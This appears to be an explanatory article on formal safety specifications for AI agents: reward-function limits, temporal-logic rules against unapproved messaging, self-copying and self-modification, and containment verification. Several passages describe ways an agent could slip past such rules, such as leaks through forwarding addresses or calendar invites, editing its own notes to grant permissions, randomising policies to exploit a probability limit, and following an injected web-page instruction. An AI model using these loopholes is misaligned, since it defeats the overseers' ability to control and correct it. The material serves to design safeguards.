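# Safety specifications that go beyond reward functions: restricting communication, self-copying and self-modification in AI systems

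## What a safety specification is

A safety specification is a precise statement of which behaviours or effects of an AI system are acceptable. For example, "The system never sends mail to an address outside this list" is a safety specification if someone has defined what counts as sending and which addresses are on the list. Given a complete record of what the system did, the statement is either true or false. By contrast, developers train AI systems to get higher scores, and usually no particular score marks the point where the system is safe enough.

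For decades, engineers have written specifications for aircraft controllers and cryptographic protocols, then tried to prove that the finished software meets them. This is harder for a modern AI system because it learns its behaviour from data rather than having engineers program it line by line.

A company might run a research agent, a language model that can read the company's files, search the web, send email, start jobs on rented cloud computers, and edit a file of its own notes, which it rereads at the start of each task. Staff give it questions ("how large is the market for cold storage in Poland?") and it writes a report. The tools the agent needs for this work would also let it do everything the company might want to forbid.

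### Rewards, utilities and losses

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of events in one run, such as reading a file, running a search and sending an email.

A *reward function* gives a number to each step the agent takes, and training pushes the agent towards policies with a high expected sum. Suppose the company gives the research agent 10 points for a report that the manager accepts and takes away 1 point for each hour of cloud computing. A policy that does the analysis itself in three hours scores 7. A policy that mails the confidential customer list to an outside consultant, who does most of the work, needs one hour and scores 9. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest

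$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward function, and the expectation averages over everything that could happen while the agent follows $\pi$.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to whole outcomes instead of steps, with higher numbers for the outcomes somebody prefers. If the company would rather have a late report and no leak than a punctual report and a leak, the late report gets the higher utility. A *loss function* measures error, and training reduces it. If a language model gave probability 0.25 to the word that came next, its error on that word under the usual loss would be $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$. If it gave 0.9, the error would be about 0.11.

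All of these are ways of ranking policies. With the reward above, the leak scores 9 and the honest analysis scores 7, but neither score shows whether the policy is acceptable. The company could subtract points for leaks. How well that works is discussed later, but some requirements provably cannot be expressed by any reward function.

### Restrictions that are not scores

A safety specification is in general something other than a reward, utility or loss function, according to the AI researcher Joar Skalse (2024). He wrote that one might, for example, forbid an AI system from communicating outside certain channels, copying itself to external computers, modifying its own source code, or obtaining information about certain kinds of things. His post, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, and announced a paper of the same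 name that he wrote with sixteen others, including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

None of these rules comes with a number. An agent that has copied itself to one outside machine has broken the rule, however good its reports were that day. A specification can be written using a condition $\varphi$ on traces, such as "no mail to an unlisted address occurs". The strict form requires every trace the system could produce to satisfy $\varphi$. A softer form requires the probability of a trace that violates $\varphi$ to be at most $\varepsilon$. Even a small $\varepsilon$ can allow frequent violations. If $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand per run and the company does a thousand independent runs a day, the limit allows about one violation every ten days on average.

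Skalse also noted that specifications include rewards, utilities and losses as special cases. "Maximise the expected return $J(\pi)$" is an instruction to keep searching, but adding a threshold $c$ gives a yes-or-no condition on a policy, $J(\pi) \geq c$, which can serve as a specification.

It may be a poor specification. With $c = 6$, the policy that leaks the customer list passes easily. So does a policy that scores 10 in half of its runs and 2 in the other half, because the condition depends only on the average, which is exactly 6. A company that cares about each run has to write something like "the return is at least 6 in 99% of runs", which is closer to a condition on traces than to a score.

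The paper requires that a system can fully satisfy a specification, because the next step is to prove that it does. This is why the specification sets a threshold instead of asking for the maximum reward. Proving that a policy maximises a reward means showing that no other policy does better, which is close to hopeless for an agent with a web browser and a mail account. If the reward has no upper limit, there may not even be a best policy. The threshold condition $J(\pi) \geq c$ is a definite claim that can be proved or refuted. The choice of $c$ still matters, since no agent can meet the specification if $c$ is higher than any achievable value.

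The opposite failure, in which an agent satisfies the rules but does nothing useful, is more common with prohibitions. A switched-off research agent sends no mail, makes no copies of itself and changes none of its code, so it satisfies every rule of this kind. A specification sets the limits of acceptable behavior, and something else, such as a reward, a task description or a person's instructions, has to make the agent useful within them.

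The paper grades specifications on a scale from level 0, no specification, to level 7. Rules like the four in Skalse's announcement require only an exact account of a few kinds of event, which is much easier to give than a complete account of what people value, though still harder than it sounds.

### The world model and the verifier

The three components of what Skalse and his co-authors call "guaranteed safe AI" are a specification, a *world model* and a *verifier*. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets its specification according to that model, or bounds the probability that it does.

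The need for a world model comes from a gap between what an AI system puts out and what then happens. Consider two rules for the research agent:

- The agent never issues a send command with an address that is not on the list.
- No confidential file reaches a competitor.

Checking the rule about the send command requires looking only at the command, but the rule about competitors concerns an outcome. The agent might mail a file to a listed address that forwards everything to a former employee, or save it in a folder that a supplier can open. Whether the rule holds depends on mail servers, access rights and people, so a proof has to include some description of them. Skalse described this as the difference between input-output relations and input-outcome relations. People care mostly about input-outcome relations, which a specification cannot cover without a world model.

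The description need not be complete. In Skalse's account the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system, and the verifier's world model need not match any model that the AI system itself contains. It should however carry uncertainty of two sorts. Some of it is chance with known odds, such as a server that fails once in a thousand requests. Some of it has no odds at all: nobody can say with what probability a stranger will put a malicious instruction on a web page that the agent reads, so the proof has to hold whether or not the stranger does it. If $W$ is the set of possibilities of this second sort, the verifier's task for a policy $\pi$ and a condition $\varphi$ on traces is to show that

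$$\text{for every } w \in W: \quad P_w^{\pi}(\varphi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is an absolute guarantee, relative to the model. Skalse also allowed for weaker results, such as a proof that the system converges towards satisfying the specification as it gets more data or computing power. That might be good enough for a rule about average energy use, but it seems close to worthless for self-copying, because an agent that converges towards never copying itself may copy itself a few times first.

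In a LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender of the framework argued that the model might not have to be very detailed for the restrictions on communication and copying. Cryptographers prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without predicting what its users will do, and engineers show that a bridge withstands an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. A proof that an AI never copies itself to an external computer, or never communicates outside one trusted channel, could likewise leave out most of the world. A sceptic in the thread doubted that this would go much beyond what ordinary software verification already does. That may be right, but ordinary software verification would be enough for these particular rules.

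*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) is a recent example of roughly that. It proves rules about the software between a language model and the outside world, without explaining the model itself. The model can act only by choosing from a fixed list of action types, each with arguments of a fixed kind. The proof treats the model as a procedure with unspecified contents that might return any action on the list at any moment, however clever or hostile the choice. It shows that for every possible sequence of these choices, the surrounding software lets through only events that comply with the policy. Moon and Varshney carried out the proof for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

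They define a trace as a sequence of triples $(s_i, a_i, e_i)$, where $s_i$ is the state of the software, $a_i$ is the action the model chose, and $e_i$ is the event that crossed the boundary as a result. A rule is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ on a single step, where $s'$ is the state afterwards. If the research agent tries to mail an unlisted address and the software refuses, the attempt appears in the trace as an action and the event is "no effect". The trace satisfies the rule, even though the agent tried to break it. Forbidding the attempt as well requires a different rule, about $a$ instead of $e$.

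Moon and Varshney still need one assumption about the world, which they call effect exclusivity: everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the list of actions and appears as an event in the model. If the research agent's cloud jobs can open their own network connections, the assumption is false, and a message can leave the company even though the proof remains valid. The approach also cannot enforce rules about content, such as a rule that reports must be truthful, because the agent's actions and their arguments don't determine whether a report is true. Moon and Varshney put truthfulness and non-deception outside their scope.

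So the guarantee covers the container but not the model's own behaviour. This fits with *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which judges that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under specified assumptions but cannot, with current methods, give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Proofs about the conventional software around the model are much closer to being feasible.

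The largest practical test of the wider programme has moved in a similar direction. It is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British public agency that funds high-risk research. Dalrymple launched it, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs it. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper", a layer that checks its outputs against a specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged timely international agreement on this less likely than before and moved £18 million from training specialised models to general tools for modelling and proof. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA attributes the change to faster AI progress, which it says also disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. The applied work now concentrates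 on cybersecurity.

The revised thesis also gives a useful example of a specification that is neither a plain prohibition nor a reward. The specification limits how much more likely a harmful outcome can be than if the system had done nothing. Companies sometimes leak confidential files even without AI, so a specification of this sort for the research agent might allow the yearly chance of a leak to rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point over the chance with the agent switched off. Checking this requires a world model good enough to estimate both chances, including the hypothetical one with the agent off.

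Ammann also argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs and small checking programs confirm them, people no longer have to trust whoever or whatever produced them. They still have to trust the specification and the assumptions around it, because a machine can prove that the research agent meets a badly worded rule just as rigorously as a well-worded one.

### What "safety" means in formal methods

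Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, uses the word "safety" more narrowly. There, a *safety property* is a condition that a finite part of a trace can permanently violate. "The agent never mails an unlisted address" is a safety property because once the forbidden mail appears in the log, nothing later can undo the violation. "Every question eventually gets an answer" is a *liveness* property, which no finite log can refute because the answer might still come. Adding a deadline, as in "every question gets an answer within an hour", makes it a safety property, since the log at minute 61 shows whether the answer came in time.

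This definition does not mention harm, so "No file name is longer than forty characters" is a safety property in the technical sense. A safety specification for an AI system may also contain conditions that are not safety properties in that sense. One is the limit on the yearly chance of a leak, because no single run shows what the chance was. Another is *noninterference*, the requirement that changing secret inputs makes no difference to what outsiders can observe. Showing a violation requires comparing at least two traces, from runs that differ only in the secret inputs. A program that monitors events as they happen can stop the agent at the moment when it would break a safety property, but the other conditions have no such moment for it to act on.

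### Three rules for the research agent

The company wants three restrictions on its agent. In plain English:

1. The agent passes information out of the company only through approved channels and only to approved recipients.
2. The agent does not start another running instance of itself, on the company's machines or anybody else's, unless an authorised person has approved it.
3. The agent does not change any part of itself that shapes its later behaviour, except its notes, and those only within set limits.

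Most people would understand these rules, but a program could not check any of them yet. A checkable version needs an *event vocabulary*, which is the list of event types the rules can mention, such as "send" or "start instance". It also needs *predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "this recipient is approved". Omissions in the vocabulary are easy to overlook. If it contains "send mail" but no event for calendar invitations, no rule can prohibit sending an invitation with the customer list pasted into its description.

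Each rule also contains a word that people may interpret differently. A web search sends the query to another company's server, so the agent passes information out every time it looks something up. A cloud job might run a short script that calls the same language model with different instructions, and it is debatable whether that script is another instance of the agent. The agent reads its notes before every task, so although they look like harmless data, writing "small jobs don't need approval" in them would in effect give the agent a new instruction.

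## Choosing between a reward, a constraint and a logical rule

The most direct way to include a prohibition in training is to subtract from the agent's reward whenever it breaks the prohibition. Suppose the company's developers have trained several versions of the research agent, and they know each version's average reward per run and the probability that a run leaks a confidential file.

| Policy | Average reward | Leak probability | Score with penalty 100 | Score with penalty 1,000 |
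|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 0.01 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 0.2 | 10 | −170 |
| D (found later) | 500 | 0.3 | 470 | 200 |

At first the developers have only A, B and C. With a penalty of 100 points per leak, B has the highest score, although it leaks a file in 1% of its runs. The developers raise the penalty to 1,000, and A then has the highest score. More training produces D, which earns 500 points and leaks in 30% of its runs. After the penalty, D's score is 200, twenty times that of A.

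A policy can make up for a penalty by earning enough reward elsewhere. At 1,000 points per leak, a policy with leak probability $p$ beats A if it earns more than $10 + 1000p$ before the penalty. The developers chose the size of the penalty by considering three policies, but training searches among policies that nobody has seen yet.

The company could instead require a leak probability of at most 0.001. B, C and D would then fail, no matter how much they earned.

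A penalty large enough to enforce the limit can also penalize policies that meet it too heavily. If the developers somehow know that no policy can earn more than 500, a penalty of 490,000 is enough to stop any policy above the limit from outscoring A. But a policy that earns 200 and leaks with probability 0.0005, well within the limit, has an expected penalty of 245, so it scores −45 and ranks below A. In practice A may not exist either, since any agent that sends email has some chance of leaking something. If every useful policy carries some risk, a very large penalty gives the highest score to the agent that does nothing. The developers would probably respond by lowering the penalty until the agent works again, and then the reward from a policy like D can outweigh the penalty.

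A penalty counts against a policy in proportion to its leak probability, whereas a constraint rules out every policy above a limit and ignores differences below it. With a limit of 0.001, a policy that earns 500 with a leak probability of 0.0011 loses to one that earns 11 with a probability of 0.0009, which seems unreasonable if the company is indifferent between those two risks. Someone also has to choose the limit, just as someone had to choose the penalty of 1,000. The limit is easier to debate because its meaning doesn't depend on the other rewards. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the leak probability is below 0.001, the developers need about 3,000 independent runs without a leak.

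### What a single reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, for most constraints, no size of penalty works, and neither does any other *scalar*, *Markovian* reward. A scalar reward is a single number per step, and a Markovian reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier.

They treat a task as an ordering of all policies from worst to best. In a multi-objective task the agent has several rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, each with its own expected total $J_1, \dots, J_k$, and some rule turns those totals into one ordering. Their theorem is that if any single Markovian reward produces the same ordering, then a weighted sum produces it too:

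$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

Roughly, this is because the expected total of any Markovian reward is a linear function of how often, on average, a policy produces each combination of situation and action, with later steps counted a little less. If a combined score depends only on $J_1, \dots, J_k$ and is also linear in these frequencies, it has to be a weighted sum of $J_1, \dots, J_k$. Skalse and Abate note that this resembles a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining many people's preferences into one.

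Let $J_1$ measure safety (say, minus the leak probability) and $J_2$ usefulness. The rule "maximise $J_2$ subject to $J_1 \geq c$" ranks policies that meet the limit by usefulness alone, and policies that miss it by safety alone. A weighted sum cannot give this ordering, because it trades safety against usefulness at the same rate everywhere. The only exceptions are degenerate cases that leave a company no decision to make, because no policy gets above the limit, every policy meets it, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

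A single Markovian reward also cannot express some other natural ways of combining goals, except in similar degenerate cases. For example, a company with three rules might want to rank policies by how many rules they satisfy, by how badly they do on the worst one, or by giving each rule strict priority over the next.

Another class of task involves sensitivity to risk. The policy from the previous section that scores 10 in half of its runs and 2 in the other half has the same average as one that always scores 6. Most managers would prefer the steady one. Economists usually model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to each outcome. The steady policy then gets $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$, and the erratic one gets an average of about 2.29. So the developers might look for a new reward whose total over any run is the square root of the old total.

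Skalse and Abate proved that two Markovian rewards cannot rank all runs the same way but produce different attitudes to risk if the discount factor, the number that rewards are multiplied by for each step of delay, is at least 0.5. (In practice it is typically 0.9 or more.) When the rankings match, the rewards' totals can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, which do not affect the attitude to risk. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how many points the agent already has, and a Markovian reward does not include that information.

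The theorem covers all sequences of situations and actions, including those that cannot occur in a particular environment. In an environment shaped like a tree, only one sequence of events leads to each situation, so the whole history can be worked out from the situation, and developers can build a reward that expresses any attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate concede this, but reply that building such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and that the same reward would produce different behaviour in another one.

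Their last class, *modal* tasks, is new. A modal task depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does. For the research agent, the equivalent might be that staff can always restore yesterday's version of its notes. Whether an edit breaks this rule depends on the backup system. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can give the right ordering, because someone can list all the situations from which restoration is possible and set the reward accordingly. But if the rule really depends on how the environment works, no single reward gives the right ordering in every environment. An agent that moves from a test server with backups to a live server without them would need a new reward, and someone would have to notice that it needed one.

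### How much of this memory and constraints can repair

These theorems do not rule out a reward that produces a perfectly good policy. If the developers already know which action they want in each situation, they can give +1 for that action and −1 for any other, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. This works for every deterministic, stationary policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate prove the same result and consider the question rather trivial in this form. It does not help the company much, since developers who could write down the right action for every situation would not need to train the system.

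Skalse and Abate look at the whole ordering of policies because training on complex problems rarely finds the best one. Training compares imperfect policies with each other, so the reward has to rank those correctly. This argument works well for language-model agents, which nobody expects to reach an optimum. It is weaker for a small controller whose best policy engineers can compute exactly.

A task can also be specified without ranking every policy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) includes one kind of task defined only by a set of acceptable policies, which is very close to a safety specification. It shows that for some of these sets, no Markovian reward puts every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

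The research agent can run into the same problem. Suppose it sends one mail in the morning and one in the evening, each through either an east or a west server, and the company wants both mails in the same server's log. East–east and west–west are acceptable, and the two mixed policies are not. Whatever reward the developers attach to each choice, the two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two mixed ones, because each pair of policies includes the same four rewards. So the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both mixed ones.

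Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a known finite environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. The percentages don't apply to real agents because these are toy environments, but the results are evidence that such failures aren't rare.

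Memory fixes the problem with the servers. If the agent's situation in the evening includes which server it used in the morning, a reward for matching it is easy to write. A *reward machine* adds this kind of memory systematically. It is a small automaton that moves between a few internal states as events happen, and its transitions determine which reward applies. One with the states "approved" and "not approved" can penalise the research agent for starting a new instance without permission. Memory also helps with risk. A language-model agent often has access to the full transcript of its run, and if the situation is defined as that transcript, it already includes the full history.

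It does not rescue the constraint. The weighted-sum theorem holds in any finite environment, however much history its situations contain. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain where the remaining obstacle lies. The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, is that everything people mean by goals can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences fit it. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of expected-utility theory:

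- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives when each becomes part of a lottery with the same alternative.
- *Continuity*: between a good and a bad prospect there is some mixture exactly as good as any prospect in between.

If preferences satisfy these four axioms, there is a reward that represents them and depends on the whole history. This reward is the change in the history's utility when the latest step is added, and computing it may require perfect memory of the history. A Markovian reward needs a fifth axiom, about how preferences between two prospects behave when the same step comes before both. The server rule breaks only that fifth axiom, so a reward with memory can express it.

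A limit on expected violations breaks independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this in a small environment with two actions, but policies A and B will do. The company prefers A, because B exceeds the limit of 0.001. Now let the agent toss a weighted coin at the start of each run, following B with probability 5% and A otherwise. It leaks with probability 0.0005, meets the limit and earns 10.1, so under the constraint the company should prefer the coin to always following A. The preference has reversed. (A coin that picked D once in 300 runs would do better still. It leaks in one run in a thousand, which is just allowed, and earns about 11.6.)

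This could mean that a constraint is not a coherent goal, or that the axioms are wrong for safety. For the company, the practical lesson seems to be that the limit was badly worded, because it ruled out D but still let the agent choose D at random now and then. An absolute ban closes this loophole, since even a small chance of choosing a policy that leaks exceeds a limit of zero. Applying the limit to each plan the agent settles on also closes it.

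Constrained optimisation fixes the limit and searches for the most useful policy within it. In a common version, the algorithm raises the penalty while the agent breaks the limit too often and lowers it when there is slack. With a fixed penalty, policies A and D tie at about 1,633 points per leak. D scores higher when the penalty is smaller and A when it is larger, and no fixed penalty singles out the mixture that the constraint favours. Skalse and Abate cite an algorithm by Tessler and colleagues (2019) that handles exactly "maximise $J_2$ subject to $J_1 \geq c$". They also report Miura's (2022) result that constraints can separate strictly more sets of acceptable policies from unacceptable ones than a single reward can.

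Skalse and Abate sketch a method for modal tasks but leave building and testing it to later work. While the agent learns its main task, it also learns to estimate how well it could return to the start if it tried. It gets no reward for moving to a state where that estimate is zero.

How much this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on what "reward" means. David Silver and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, claimed that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes this. Silver and colleagues are right about weighted combinations, since a scalar reward can express a weighted sum. They are right about risk only if the reward or the agent's state includes enough history. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*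 (2024) adds that scalar rewards rule out goals that people cannot compare, and recommends being open to other languages for stating goals.

There is no obvious best alternative to reward functions. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, based on the orderings of policies that each can produce. Reward machines and linear temporal logic, a language for statements about order in time, can each express some tasks that the other cannot. The formalisms at the top of the comparison can express everything that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise objectives written in them in general. They advise developers to know several formalisms and choose one based on the task.

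### Kinds of logical rule

Checking a logical rule doesn't require assigning points to anything. Different rules need different logics. The formulas below use events such as $\textit{send}(r)$, for sending mail to recipient $r$, and yes-or-no conditions such as $\textit{approved}(r)$. The arrow $\rightarrow$ means "if … then", $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or".

An *invariant* has to hold at every moment of a run. With $\Box$ for "always", the rule against mailing strangers becomes

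$$\Box\,\big(\textit{send}(r) \rightarrow \textit{approved}(r)\big).$$

Each mail passes or fails by itself, so this is about as easy as rules get.

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, adds order in time. Besides $\Box$ it has $\Diamond$ for "eventually", $\bigcirc$ for "at the next step" and $\mathcal{U}$ for "until". The rule that the agent starts no new instance before somebody approves it is

$$(\neg \textit{start} \;\mathcal{U}\; \textit{approve}) \;\lor\; \Box\, \neg \textit{start}.$$

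The part after $\lor$ is needed because "until" requires the approval to arrive at some point. Without that part, an agent that never asks for approval and never starts anything would break the rule. The formula still lets one approval permit any number of instances for the rest of the run. Adding $\Box(\textit{start} \rightarrow \bigcirc \psi)$, where $\psi$ is the formula above, fixes this by requiring a new approval after each start before the agent can start another instance.

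LTL describes single runs and has no probabilities. *Probabilistic computation tree logic*, PCTL, can bound the chance that something happens:

$$P_{\leq 0.001}\,[\,\Diamond\, \textit{leak}\,]$$

PCTL also lets one bound sit inside another formula, which is what the coin-tossing agent calls for. Let $\textit{plan}$ be true at the moment when the agent has just settled on how to do a task. Then

$$P_{\geq 1}\,\big[\,\Box\,(\textit{plan} \rightarrow P_{\leq 0.001}[\,\Diamond\, \textit{leak}\,])\,\big]$$

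requires the limit to hold from every such moment. When the coin has picked D, the chance of a leak from there on is 0.3, and the rule fails. Of course, this works only if the description of the system shows the result of the toss. If the random choice happens somewhere inside the language model and the description leaves it out, the formula is no stricter than the simple bound.

Some rules compare runs. A web page may contain text such as "forward your files to this address", and the company may want the contents of untrusted pages to make no difference to whom the agent mails. No single run can show a violation, because the question is what the agent would have done if the page had been different. A rule of this kind is a *hyperproperty*, and noninterference, from the previous section, is another example. HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over traces, so that for two traces $t_1$ and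 $t_2$ one can write

$$\forall t_1\, \forall t_2:\;\; \Box\,(\textit{trusted}_{t_1} = \textit{trusted}_{t_2}) \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,(\textit{recipients}_{t_1} = \textit{recipients}_{t_2}).$$

Here $\textit{trusted}$ stands for everything the agent receives from staff and company files. The rule deliberately leaves out the text of the report, which should depend on what the agent reads. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs may differ. Applying the rule to them therefore requires either treating the random draws as part of the input or comparing probabilities instead of individual traces.

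The last kind concerns possibility. *Computation tree logic*, CTL, treats the future as a branching tree, with $A$ for "on every branch", $E$ for "on some branch", $G$ for "always" and $F$ for "eventually". The rule that it must always remain possible to restore the agent's notes is

$$AG\,(EF\; \textit{restored}).$$

Skalse and Abate point out that LTL cannot express this, because it covers only what actually happens, and staff may never need to restore anything. However, the formula holds even if the only branch with a restoration is one where the agent cooperates. A company that wants to restore the notes against the agent's resistance needs a stronger rule requiring that restoration be possible whatever the agent does.

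A counterfactual rule compares the world with an alternative. The limit on added risk in the previous section is a rule of this kind. For the leak, it becomes $P^{\pi}(\textit{leak}) \leq P^{\text{off}}(\textit{leak}) + 0.001$, where "off" is the world in which the agent never runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists probabilistic temporal logic, counterfactual queries and hyperproperties as things a specification may contain but reward functions typically cannot express.

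Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, matched about twenty example rules for AI agents to suitable logics and marked whether each already appeared in research on agent reliability. A selection that bears on the research agent:

| Rule | Suitable logic | In earlier research? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of a permission after its withdrawal | LTL | Yes |
| A sub-agent starts with no permissions that its parent lacks | Permission logics | Yes |
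| No external message derived from a confidential source | Information-flow logics | Yes |
| Probability of reaching an unsafe state at most $\varepsilon$ | PCTL or probabilistic LTL | Yes |
| Output independent of a marked junk source | HyperLTL or similar | Not as stated, but a natural extension |
| Secret input and visible output share at most $n$ bits | First-order logic with arithmetic | Not as stated, but a natural extension |
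| No belief kept after contrary evidence | Dynamic epistemic logic | Speculative |

Barke and Murali do not think expressive power should decide the choice, since English is enough to convey a rule. A logic is useful because it comes with algorithms for checking rules, and these differ greatly in which rules they can handle and how long they take. So it makes sense to use the weakest logic that can state the rule, and to keep HyperLTL for rules that compare runs.

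### What the event vocabulary leaves out

A correct formula can still miss the harm. Barke and Murali give the example of an email agent whose rules can refer to only two kinds of event, reading a mail and sending one. One rule requires the agent to reply when it reads a mail from a certain sender, unless the address accepts no replies. The agent reads the mail, leaks a password and sends the reply. The trace records only the read and the reply, so the agent has obeyed the rule. Changing the formula won't help, because the vocabulary has no event for the leak. If two agents produce the same traces in a given vocabulary, they obey and break the same rules in that vocabulary, even if only one of them leaks passwords.

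Barke and Murali suggest making the specification restrictive by default. The company lists the permitted events, and anything else counts as a violation. An agent permitted only to read and answer mail then breaks the specification by leaking the password. This is clearly better than listing forbidden events, but it has two limits. The logging software still has to record that something happened, even if it cannot classify it. And if the password goes out in the body of the permitted reply, the trace again contains one mail read and one reply sent. Catching that requires a finer vocabulary, in which a send event includes the message's contents or a record of where they came from.

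Making the vocabulary richer brings another difficulty: the same run can correspond to more than one trace. Barke and Murali describe an agent that acquires a resource and then delegates work on it to a sub-agent, under the rule that nobody may acquire a resource again before somebody releases it. Suppose the research agent has locked its notes file and starts a helper to tidy it. One logging program writes down the agent's release when the helper takes over:

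> acquire (agent), release (agent), acquire (helper), release (helper)

Another writes it down when the whole job is finished:

> acquire (agent), acquire (helper), release (helper), release (agent)

The first log satisfies the rule and the second breaks it, although the agent and its helper did exactly the same things. Which log is right depends on the definition of "release". It could mean the moment when the operating system drops the lock, or the moment when the agent no longer intends to use the file. Barke and Murali conclude that the procedure for turning real executions into traces needs its own careful, formal definition alongside the rules. If two engineers can produce different traces from the same run, a proof about traces gives little information about the agent.

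The conditions in the formulas can also be unreliable. A program can check definitively whether an address is on a list, but another language model may have to judge whether a document is confidential. If that model misses one confidential document in fifty, the agent can send out the missed ones while every formula about confidential documents still comes out true. Barke and Murali know of no general theory for reasoning with such fallible conditions. Until there is one, the company is better off with conditions that a simple program can look up, such as a label that staff attach to each file, even though they will sometimes forget to attach it.

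### A formal draft for the research agent

The company can now choose a form for each of its requirements. It will gladly pay for an extra hour of cloud computing to get a better report, so a penalty of 1 point per hour is the right choice there. It won't accept unapproved copies in exchange for any number of good reports, so it forbids them with a logical rule. It can make leaks through other people's servers unlikely but can't rule them out, so it sets a limit on their probability.

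The draft is then to maximise the average reward for accepted reports, less cloud costs, among the policies that satisfy all of the following:

1. $\Box\,(\textit{send}(c, r) \rightarrow \textit{channel}(c) \land \textit{approved}(r))$: the agent sends only through an approved channel $c$ and to an approved recipient $r$.
2. $\psi \land \Box\,(\textit{start} \rightarrow \bigcirc \psi)$: every new instance needs an approval of its own.
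3. $\Box\,(\textit{modify}(x) \rightarrow x = \textit{notes})$: the agent changes no part of itself except its notes.
4. $\Box\, \neg \textit{other}$: nothing happens that the logging software detects but cannot classify.
5. $P_{\geq 1}[\,\Box\,(\textit{plan} \rightarrow P_{\leq 0.001}[\,\Diamond\, \textit{leak}\,])\,]$: whenever the agent settles on a plan, the chance of a leak from then on is at most one in a thousand.

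Rules 1 to 4 require only a log of what the agent did. Rule 5 is about the probability of an outcome, so it also requires a world model. If that model is poor, rule 5 loses its value, but the other four are unaffected.

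## Deciding which behaviours to forbid

The company based its three restrictions on its own worries, but it could have started from a public list. Since 2023, scientists and international bodies have publicly proposed lists of *red lines* for AI, which are behaviours that an AI system must never show. Most of these lists include self-copying, and several include self-improvement.

A red line expresses a public judgement, which logic can't supply, about which events are so bad that no amount of useful work makes up for them. No program can check a red line as written, because it doesn't define an event vocabulary or predicates. Someone has to translate it into a condition on traces, and small differences in wording lead to very different conditions.

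### Russell's case for specific bans

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued in a 2023 statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, that regulators could not yet rely instead on a single general rule such as "no AI system may cause serious harm". He wrote that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival, or how to identify the earlier systems that might develop into them. Regulators also can't prescribe an approved design, as they do for standard nuclear plants, because general-purpose AI has no design with known safety properties.

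They can, however, name behaviours that are plainly unacceptable. Russell's technical examples were self-replication and breaking into other computers. He added defamation of real people, and suggested a rule against divulging secrets accidentally included in the training data. A provider would have to withdraw a system that did any of these things from the market immediately, and might also pay a fine. He described such requirements as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

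Russell argues that providers should have to prove their systems are safe, as regulators already require for aircraft, medicines and, to use his example, sandwiches. In *AI Governance Day*, a report by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, he compares this proof to airworthiness certificates and clinical trials, which come before the sale. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement by CHAI, a research centre he founded, he says that if developers cannot demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

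Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports the view that developers should show that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold, and gives the example of a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown. Confirming a leak limit of 0.001 took about 3,000 clean runs. By the same arithmetic, confirming a one-in-a-million yearly limit would take about three million years without a meltdown, or 300 years with 10,000 identical plants. The evidence therefore has to come largely from analysing the design.

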